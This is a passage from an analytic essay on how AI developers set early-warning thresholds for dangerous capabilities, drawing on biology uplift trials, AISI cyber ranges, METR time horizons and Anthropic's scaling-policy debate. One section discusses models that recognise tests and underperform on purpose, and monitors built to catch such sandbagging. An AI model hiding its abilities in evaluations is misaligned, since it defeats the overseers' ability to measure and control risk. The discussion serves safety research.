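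Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The models used in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

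Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it.

The researchers suggest that benchmarks overstate the help novices get because experts write the questions and novices may not notice wrong answers. In the DNA task, models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and participants with AI asked for the right materials no more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have underused the models. Forty percent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although those who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

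The trial does not rule out a large effect in either direction. So few people finished that the ratio between the two success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24, a large hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Unlike the main result, the partial results favored the AI group. With AI, 68.8 percent of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI improved performance on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These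 analyses were partly exploratory, so they count for less than the preregistered main analysis. But they suggest that a future trial should use progress through the steps as its early-warning indicator, because that measure can change even while almost nobody finishes. The completion rate stays near zero until the model is already a great help.

Trials of this kind relate most closely to a threshold about novices and are hard for a model to game, but they are slow. The last session took place in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, by which time all three companies had released stronger models. The Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run such trials for every model and suggests running them periodically. A developer could then use each trial to check whether it is still interpreting the results of its cheaper tests correctly.

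### Simulated attacks

Cybersecurity evaluators can run tests that are closer to the real harm and cost less, because an attack on a simulated network needs neither a laboratory nor volunteers. One of the two kinds of test AISI uses is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each challenge is a component task because it tests a particular skill in isolation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them a year later.

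The other kind is a full simulation. AISI's range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and a model must take 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

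The number of steps a model completes gives earlier warning than the number of complete attacks. Suppose all 32 steps are equally difficult and one failure ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step with probability p finishes with probability p^32 and completes p(1 − p^32)/(1 − p) steps on average. At p = 0.90 it completes about 9 steps and finishes 3 percent of its attempts. At 0.95 it completes 15 and finishes 19 percent, and at 0.98 it completes 23 and finishes 52 percent. The weakest of these models would probably not finish any of ten attempts, so an evaluator who counted only complete attacks would probably miss that it already completes more than a quarter of the steps on average. Real steps vary in difficulty, so the pattern won't be this smooth.

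In this case, the steps gave only about two months of warning, from the release of a model that got halfway to the announcement of one that could finish.

A low score on a simulation can also mislead. The first version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

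High scores are also limited as evidence, because no one defends either range and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the models can attack small, weakly defended networks once they have a way in, but that their ability against well-defended ones is uncertain. Now that models have completed both ranges, AISI is building harder ones with active defences. Evaluators can still use the existing ranges to show that a weaker model falls short, but can no longer use them to detect that the strongest models are approaching a threshold for attacks on hardened targets.

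### Trends across models and the ceiling of a test

A single score gives no indication of speed. Evaluators therefore also look for measurements that they can plot over several generations of models. The best known is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. If a task takes a person time t, METR's curve for the model's chance of success has the form

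P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours is thus a measure of difficulty in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that it does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person can do in that time.

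*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. A steady trend would help a developer estimate when a future model will reach a given level.

To find h, evaluators need some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. In early 2026, they began to run out of tasks that models failed. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval spans about fifteen months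 of progress. In May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

AISI ran into the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. If those six were a random sample, a model able to do only 61 percent of such tasks would still complete all six about one time in twenty. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to keep its measurements comparable, although it allows up to 100 million on its ranges. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit leaves some room for scores to rise, but it also makes models look weaker than they are. A developer could use such a score to follow a trend, but should not use it to rule out a capability.

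A saturated test therefore stops giving useful warning just when models are improving fastest and the developer most needs it. METR published a new version in November 2026 with much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, if a suite's longest tasks are four times as long as those models can complete now, models will reach them in about seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

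The measure has other weaknesses as a warning. It is only loosely connected to most thresholds, because horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 stood, contained only 14 tasks, and that their topics were public, so a company could train for them even by accident. One reader replied to that post that six years of data and similar trends elsewhere support the case for exponential progress. Both can be right, because the direction of the trend is well supported but the position of any one model on it is uncertain. An alert threshold depends on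 that position, which can also change with the method of analysis. METR corrected a mistake in its analysis in March 2026.

Forecasts from trends can also be badly wrong. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar measure for problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the research team had forecast horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Later in 2026, they estimated Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, and their tasks were also close to saturation.

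One way to keep models from reaching a test's maximum score is to replace pass or fail with a measure that has no maximum. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve equal improvements. In a contest to train a small language model faster, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Each run could cost up to $10,000, so the test is too expensive to run every week.

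The other way is to add tasks that need judgement. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Scores on such tasks have plenty of room to rise, and grading them by hand catches faults that automatic scoring misses. METR had earlier seen a model write code that often passed every automatic test but very rarely satisfied a human reviewer. However, someone has to read the work, and graders may disagree.

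### Expert judgement and incidents

Asking experts how close a model is to a threshold is quick, works for abilities that nobody can yet test, and has no maximum score for models to reach. But the evidence on its accuracy is discouraging. The forecasters in the biology trial expected far too much of AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had made them faster. Experts have also underestimated AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team was surprised by how much AI sped up research at Anthropic. An opinion is also easy to distort if the expert works for the company whose release depends on it. Experts are probably more useful for choosing the tests and making written forecasts that others can later check than for giving the warning themselves.

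Incidents in actual use are the most realistic evidence available. They are lagging indicators of the harm they involve, but they can give early warning of something worse. In Karnofsky's example, if a model made fraud easier, the first cases would prompt banks to improve their detection, perhaps before losses became very large. The Frontier Model Forum likewise thinks that releasing a model in a form the developer can quickly change helps mainly with risks that grow gradually. With a biological weapon, the first incident could be the catastrophe itself. Developers also see only part of what people do with their models, particularly once someone else holds the weights. Studying how people use older and openly released models, as the Forum suggests, can improve the next round of tests, although a developer cannot recall an open model if its use turns out to be alarming.

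## Setting the alert threshold and the testing schedule

Once a developer has an early-warning indicator, the developer has to choose the score at which it will act. If that score is too close to the capability threshold, a model can cross the threshold while the developer is still building safeguards. If it is far too low, every new model sets off the alert and staff learn to ignore it. The right distance depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, how long safeguards take to install, and how much of a model's ability the tests fail to bring out.

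### Deriving the safety buffer

Suppose a developer uses METR's time horizon as its indicator and sets its capability threshold at a horizon of C hours. It tests its best model every I months and needs M months to install safeguards. Horizons double every D months. Its testers rarely get the most out of a model, so the developer assumes the true horizon could be e times the measured one.

The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert threshold, A, so that the developer does nothing. The model's true horizon may already be e × A. By the next test, I months later, the developer's best model will have a horizon of e × A × 2^(I/D). This time the alert goes off, and the developer starts work on safeguards. When it finishes, M months later, the horizon will be e × A × 2^((I+M)/D). The safeguards are in time only if that figure is no higher than C, so the highest safe alert threshold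 is

A = C / (e × 2^((I+M)/D)).

With invented inputs of C = 40 hours, I = 2 months, M = 4 months and e = 1.5, and horizons that double every 4 months, the alert threshold is about 9.4 hours. A model that measures just under 9.4 hours may have a true horizon of 14 hours. Two months later the true horizon is 20 hours and the alert goes off. After four more months it is 40 hours, just as the safeguards are ready.

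The alert threshold depends heavily on the doubling time. At 7 months, METR's original estimate for the period since 2019, the threshold rises to 14.7 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 131 days, or a little over 4 months, for the trend since 2023, and 89 days for the trend since 2024. At 89 days, the threshold falls to 6.4 hours. The 89-day estimate rests on the fewest models. METR also calculated it before a correction that lowered the newest models' scores more than the older ones', so it is probably somewhat too short. A developer still has reason to plan for fast progress, because an alert based on a doubling time that is too long will come too late.

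The formula assumes smooth growth, but a developer's best model improves in jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written by a METR staff member, reports that the longest measured horizon rose from about 5 hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That rise is equivalent to doubling every two months. In January the staff member had thought 24 hours most likely for the end of 2026, but by February expected more than 100. If the developer in the example measured 12 hours and the horizon kept doubling every two months, the true horizon could be 72 hours by the time the developer's safeguards were ready.

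The capability threshold must also use the same units and success rate as the indicator. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent.

Testing takes time too. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, partly because reviewers must check suspicious runs by hand. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can finish automated benchmarks within days, while tests of specific dangerous skills take up to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are worrying. Adding two weeks for testing to the example lowers the alert threshold from 9.4 hours to 8.7.

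A developer can use a smaller buffer if it is willing to halt development as soon as the alert goes off. The model then does not improve while the safeguards are being built, so M drops out of the formula and the alert threshold in the example doubles to about 19 hours. This higher threshold is reasonable only if the developer will really halt, because continuing to train after an alert at 19 hours would leave it no time to prepare.

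### False alarms and misses

Chance affects every test result, and the formula has no separate allowance for it. Suppose the indicator is a set of 20 tasks and the alert goes off at 10 passes. If a model passes each task independently with probability p, the probability of an alert is

Σ (from k = 10 to 20) of (20 choose k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k).

A model with a true pass rate of 40 percent wrongly sets off the alert about 24 percent of the time. A model with a true pass rate of 60 percent fails to set it off about 13 percent of the time.

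Lowering the alert to 8 passes reduces the chance of missing the stronger model to 2 percent, but the weaker model then sets off the alert 58 percent of the time. Only a longer test reduces both errors. With 80 tasks and an alert at 40 passes, both error rates fall below 5 percent.

That improvement requires 80 dissimilar tasks. METR's suite of about 230 tasks contains only about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results only on the rest.

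After a false alarm, the developer spends some weeks on closer testing, and may delay a release or add safeguards it turns out not to need yet. Frequent false alarms also give staff a reason to raise the alert threshold or treat alerts as a formality. After a miss, the developer may release a dangerous model without safeguards, or leave its weights where thieves can reach them, and it cannot undo either.

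The alert threshold should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a false alarm causes a loss of F and a miss causes a loss of L, acting has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of danger is above F / (F + L). If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is about 5 percent. Nobody knows L precisely, but a false alarm that only leads to more testing does little harm, so the developer should accept many false alarms at this stage. It can require stronger evidence before taking steps that would do more harm if the alarm were false.

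If the developer wants its safeguards to be ready even when one test fails to set off the alert, it has to count the testing interval twice. In the example, this lowers the alert threshold from 9.4 hours to 6.7.

### When to test

Developers have mostly tied their testing schedules to effective compute, with a time limit as a second trigger. The table includes *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, METR's template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones.

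| Rule | Growth in effective compute that triggers a test | Time that triggers a test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 3 months | Replaced |
| Google, 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning | Replaced |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 times, judged by automated tests | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | Replaced in February 2026 |
| METR template | 4 times | 6 months | A model for others, binding on nobody |

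The two triggers catch different kinds of progress. Compute rises sharply when a company trains a larger model, but fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model more capable with little extra compute. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. A developer that counted only training compute could therefore go a long time without testing a model that kept improving.

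Google aimed to design warning tests that a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the capability threshold. This buffer equaled Google's testing interval, so it allowed for I in the formula but not for M. To make up for this, Google said that if safeguards were not ready, it would pause development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise warning tests. The last option weakens the rule, since a developer could respond to an alert by testing again while it continued training. Anthropic's 2023 buffer was sixfold and its testing interval fourfold, which left some room for a test to overrun.

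Time limits between tests are easier for outsiders to follow than multiples of effective compute, which only the developer can calculate. They also directly show how a longer interval affects the alert threshold. With a doubling time of 4 months and the other inputs from the example, a developer that tests every three months needs an alert threshold of 7.9 hours, while one that tests every six months needs a threshold of 4.7 hours. A developer that lengthens its interval without lowering its alert threshold reduces its safety buffer.

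In its February 2025 framework, Google promised to test its most powerful models regularly, with extra tests for models that were a large advance on earlier ones. This is more flexible than a fixed multiple, and sensible if someone monitors progress continuously. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that track quick indicators during training and investigate as soon as a score departs from the usual pattern. But "regularly" doesn't specify a value for I, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

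Under the METR template, a developer that wants to train a stronger model must first write an argument that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a threshold without the necessary safeguards. The argument must be based on test results and forecasts, and an outside organisation must approve it. The developer must also stop further development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security is adequate, a deadline that an alert threshold alone does not set.

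### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's alerts in 2025 are the clearest public examples of a developer using a separate alert threshold. In its technical report on Gemini 2.5, the company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cybersecurity capability level, defined for models that make high-impact attacks much cheaper to carry out. It judged that the model had not reached the level itself, because the model still struggled with the hardest challenges, which were the closest to real attacks. The company thought new versions might reach the level within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

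Later that year, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to assess the model. In its November safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company again recorded a cybersecurity alert but did not conclude that the model had reached the capability level. The model solved nearly all the hard challenges in the older test set but completed none from start to finish in a newer, harder set.

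The alert worked in each case, since the company prepared before it believed a model was dangerous. The Gemini 3 Pro decision is harder to assess from outside. The older challenges could no longer show that the model fell short, so the judgement depended on the newer ones. The model failed all of those, which is reassuring only if a model that could greatly help an attacker would have solved some.

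### Elicitation and the missing part of the score

The factor e in the formula stands for the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do for someone who tried harder. The METR template would have testers try to close this gap before concluding that a model cannot do a task. They would make the kind of effort that a criminal with the model's weights and code might make, which could include training the model on the harmful task and having several copies work together.

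When METR evaluates a model, staff first try it on a small set of practice tasks. They use these tasks to choose the software that lets the model use tools, and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Adjusting the software on the final tasks instead could produce a score that the model would not repeat elsewhere. Afterwards, METR checks whether the model cheated and whether it had enough computing budget to finish.

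Weak elicitation shortens the buffer. Suppose the developer in the example assumes that e is 1.5 when it is actually 3. A model that measures just under 9.4 hours then has a real horizon of 28 hours, and its successor reaches 40 hours two months later, on the day of the next test. The alert goes off just as the model crosses the capability threshold, with four months of work on safeguards still to do. In general, underestimating e by a factor of two shortens the buffer by one doubling time.

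A developer can estimate e by giving a second team more time and money and seeing how much the score rises. It should repeat the exercise with each generation of models, because new tools and prompting methods can increase the gap. The estimate is only a lower bound, since someone outside may find a method that neither team tried.

No fixed value of e protects against a model that underperforms on purpose. Poor prompting might halve a score, but a model that recognised the test and had a reason to hide an ability could stay below any alert threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks an ability, though this doesn't show that models are already hiding dangerous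 ones.

Developers therefore need evidence besides the score. METR says in its *Progress Report* (2026) that it has improved the automated monitors it uses to catch cheating and deliberate underperformance. It also gave models a hidden second task alongside an ordinary one and had another model check for signs of the hidden task. The relative strength of the two models affected how often the monitor detected the second task. This is a problem for a company testing its most capable model, because it may have no stronger model to use as a monitor.

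### When the measuring instrument changes

A revised measurement can move a model across a fixed alert threshold even when the model hasn't changed. On 20 February 2026, METR published a time horizon of about 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, and the figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. A developer with a 12-hour threshold would have had an alert in February but not after the correction.

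METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake. When METR fitted each model's success curve, its software applied a penalty to steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length, so the mistake overstated the newest models' time horizons. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier models.

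The correction was small compared with other uncertainties in the same estimate. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. METR also estimated the effect of errors in its figures for how long tasks take people, though it warns against relying on the exact results. The table compares each estimate with the three alert thresholds worked out above and the 12-hour trigger to show which it would reach.

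| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon | 6.4 hours | 9.4 hours | 12 hours | 14.7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 14 h 30 min | Alert | Alert | Alert | No alert |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min | Alert | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task times | 7 h 38 min | Alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
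| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task times | 5 h 20 min | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |

The estimated time horizon can even fall when a model's results improve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve dropped more steeply without the occasional failures on easy tasks. The real results would have triggered an alert set at 9.4 hours, but the improved results would not have.

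The upper end of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 66 hours, five and a half times the central estimate, while the buffer in the example, from 9.4 hours to 40, is only a factor of about four. A developer that acted unless it could rule out a 40-hour horizon would therefore have had to treat Opus 4.6 as possibly over the capability threshold, both before and after the correction. More tasks in the relevant range would help such a developer more than a better formula would. Results on individual tasks also help. The METR staff member noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, which is a reason to take the alert seriously whether the estimate is above or below 12 hours.

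Whether the alert threshold should move with a correction depends on how the developer chose the threshold. If it chose 12 hours because an earlier model with that score had shown a worrying ability, it should recalculate that model's score and move the threshold to match. If it based the 12 hours on how long a dangerous task takes a person, it should leave the threshold unchanged.

A developer can settle most of this when it writes the rule, by specifying which versions of the test and analysis count and how it will handle corrections. A cautious rule would let a correction trigger a new alert immediately, but cancel an existing alert only after the closer testing was complete. Under that rule, the developer with the 12-hour trigger would have started its investigation in February and finished it, even though the corrected result fell one minute short.

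## Fixing the rule before the results are in

A developer that has set a threshold, an indicator and an alert score still has choices to make once the results arrive. Those choices can weaken a rule even when everyone is honest, because the evidence often supports several reasonable readings and the people choosing between them know which one allows the release.

### How criteria drift

Suppose the hypothetical developer has another model ready and plans to release it in three weeks. The developer has decided to treat any model that completes at least 32 of its 40 simulated break-ins as over the capability threshold, and the new model completes 33.

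One engineer notices that two of the solved break-ins closely resemble exercises with solutions online, so the model may have memorised those solutions. Another points out that the model solved three others only once each in five attempts, and that nobody had agreed how many successes were needed for a break-in to count as solved. The head of security recalls that the threshold of 32 was a guess and now thinks 35 would have been better.

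All three may be right, and any of their suggestions could bring the model below the threshold. Dropping the two suspect break-ins leaves 31 successes, below the threshold of 32. But 31 out of 38 is 82 percent, above the 80 percent that 32 out of 40 would be. The result depends on whether the rule refers to a number or a share, which the developer never specified.

The problem is that staff raised these points only because the score was 33. If it had been 31, probably nobody would have searched the logs for a server crash that deprived the model of two successes. A developer that rechecks only scores of 32 or more, and usually finds two successes to discount, effectively has a threshold of 34, even if every correction is sound.

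Having several tests gives the developer more room to choose. In the earlier example, a model with a true pass rate of 60 percent had about a 13 percent chance of staying below an alert set at 10 passes out of 20. With four independent tests of this kind, the chance that at least one looks reassuring is

1 − (1 − 0.1275)^4 ≈ 0.42.

If the developer names one test beforehand, it has a 13 percent chance of a misleadingly low result. If it runs four and afterwards cites whichever it finds most informative, the chance is 42 percent. With such a result, it can truthfully report that the model scored below the alert threshold on a standard test.

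The extra tests do harm only because the developer has not decided how to combine them. If it had pooled all 80 tasks and set the alert at 40 passes, it would have missed the same model only about 3 percent of the time. It could also have promised to act if any one of the four tests raised an alert. That rule would almost never miss the model, but it would raise a false alarm 67 percent of the time for a weaker model with a true pass rate of 40 percent.

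Real tests often share similar tasks, so their results are not fully independent and the chance of a misleading result is lower than 42 percent. But tests also differ in difficulty, and a model is more likely to fail a harder test, which makes a reassuring result easier to find.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have a similar problem. A trial may record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, some of which will look favourable by chance. Public registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States let researchers declare their main outcome in advance.

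Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were registered in advance, and 17 of them (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 trials published later were registered before publication, and only 2 of them (8 percent) showed a significant benefit.

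Twelve of the 25 registered trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half might have reported success, which is not far from the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. They found little change in how often trials used placebos, which makes one rival explanation less likely, but ordinary cardiac care had improved and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, so some researchers may have registered well after their trials were under way, though still before publication.

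Other research is mixed. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* reports favourable findings in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones, though only 35 of the trials compared were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One explanation it offers is that researchers registered trials early when they expected them to go well.

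Registration also does little if nobody compares the declared outcomes with the reported ones. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a guideline requiring researchers to report the outcomes they had specified and to explain any changes. The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. Trial researchers correctly reported 76 percent of their main outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying so.

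The team sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Some editors seemed not to understand that researchers may change an outcome if they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted disclosed changes as correct reporting. Most of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes, and the team did not judge whether they altered a trial's conclusions. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that undisclosed changes are common than that they mislead doctors about which drugs work.

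One important similarity with AI is that, in both fields, the people who interpret the results often benefit from a particular answer, and they can find support for it in a large set of measurements.

But drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, which a careless trial may miss, while an AI developer with a release planned hopes to find none and gets a reassuring score if it prompts its model carelessly. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how hard its testers will try as well as what they will measure. It also has to expect its tests to become obsolete within months, while drug trials can keep using death as an outcome for decades. Goldacre's team also had public registry entries to check against, and few AI developers publish anything as specific before they test a model.

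### What to fix in advance

The table lists what a developer needs to settle before it sees the results, with invented examples for the break-in tests.

| Item | What the developer might write | What it could do if it left this open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold text | With the model's help, a person with no security training can take over the controls of a utility with ordinary defences within a month | Decide that "ordinary" means well defended |
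| Test version | The forty break-ins in version 3; testers replace any with leaked solutions before the model sees them | Drop the break-ins that the model solved |
| Elicitation effort | Four engineers for two weeks, with fine-tuning and $2,000 of computing time per break-in | Stop trying once the score looks low |
| Scoring | Five attempts at each break-in, and one success counts | Require success in most attempts |
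| Decision rule | At 32 or more, the model is over the threshold; from 20 to 31, a trial with novices must rule it out | Ask whether the trial proves danger |
| Who decides | A safety officer who does not report to the head of product, after an outside reviewer has commented | Let the launch team decide |
| Consequence | No release until outside specialists have failed to get usable help with an attack | Release with a promise to monitor customers |
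| Procedure for changes | Publish the change and the reasons; apply it only to models whose tests have not begun | Change any of the other items after seeing the score |

The last item protects the other seven. Under it, the engineer who found the leaked solutions could still have the test repaired, but the repair would apply to the next model. The current model would count as over the threshold, so the developer might have to delay a safe model.

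Even after fixing the rule, the developer should investigate if a tester happens to see the model do something alarming that the forty break-ins do not cover. A sensible rule lets the developer use unplanned evidence to add safeguards immediately but not to remove them, because a planned release creates pressure to find reasons to remove them.

The tasks themselves can stay secret with an outside body, while the developer publishes the version number, the scoring method and the decision rule.

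### The case against binding oneself

In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from this approach. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind, according to a CNN report published by CP24. In the new version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that some of them had been unilateral commitments in the old policy.

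The company retained some obligations. It promises to maintain or improve its protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, and to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them.

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself rather than the company. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and now thinks good binding commitments are harder to write than he had believed.

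One of Karnofsky's reasons is that people wrote the thresholds before they knew what the evidence would look like. They imagined a line that a model would visibly cross. In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger safeguards because it could no longer show well enough that its model posed little risk of helping with biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls the wide range between clearly low and clearly high risk a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

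This uncertainty is a reason to allow more flexibility than the table above does. Developers may learn most about a danger shortly before they have to decide how to respond, so an honest, well-informed person might lower a requirement at the last minute. A rule that forbids late changes then forces the company to act on its older, poorer understanding.

Another objection, made by Anthropic, is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down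 alone without regulation.

Pausing could have very serious downsides. Karnofsky writes that many people understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached certain capabilities, and that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those capabilities within two years. He sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect is similar. A pause might be worthwhile if it persuaded governments to act, but he thinks a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

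Rigid rules can also distort the judgements they depend on. It is much harder to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold if that conclusion would oblige the company to stop work for years. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's risk assessment came under distorting pressure as staff prepared for the next safety level. He also worries that people who find a requirement unreasonable will satisfy its wording without achieving its purpose.

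Committing to a rule in advance can also distort priorities. Karnofsky thinks the old policy's emphasis on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements in general security. Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. A precise commitment would have avoided that confusion, but one that covered such theft might have bound the company to a goal that Karnofsky considers unrealistic for the time available.

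### Replies to Anthropic

Karnofsky's own account contains some of the best evidence for specific rules. He believes that without something very like the old policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into helping with biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers that block dangerous requests largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Many departments then had to cooperate, including people who had other priorities or doubted the danger.

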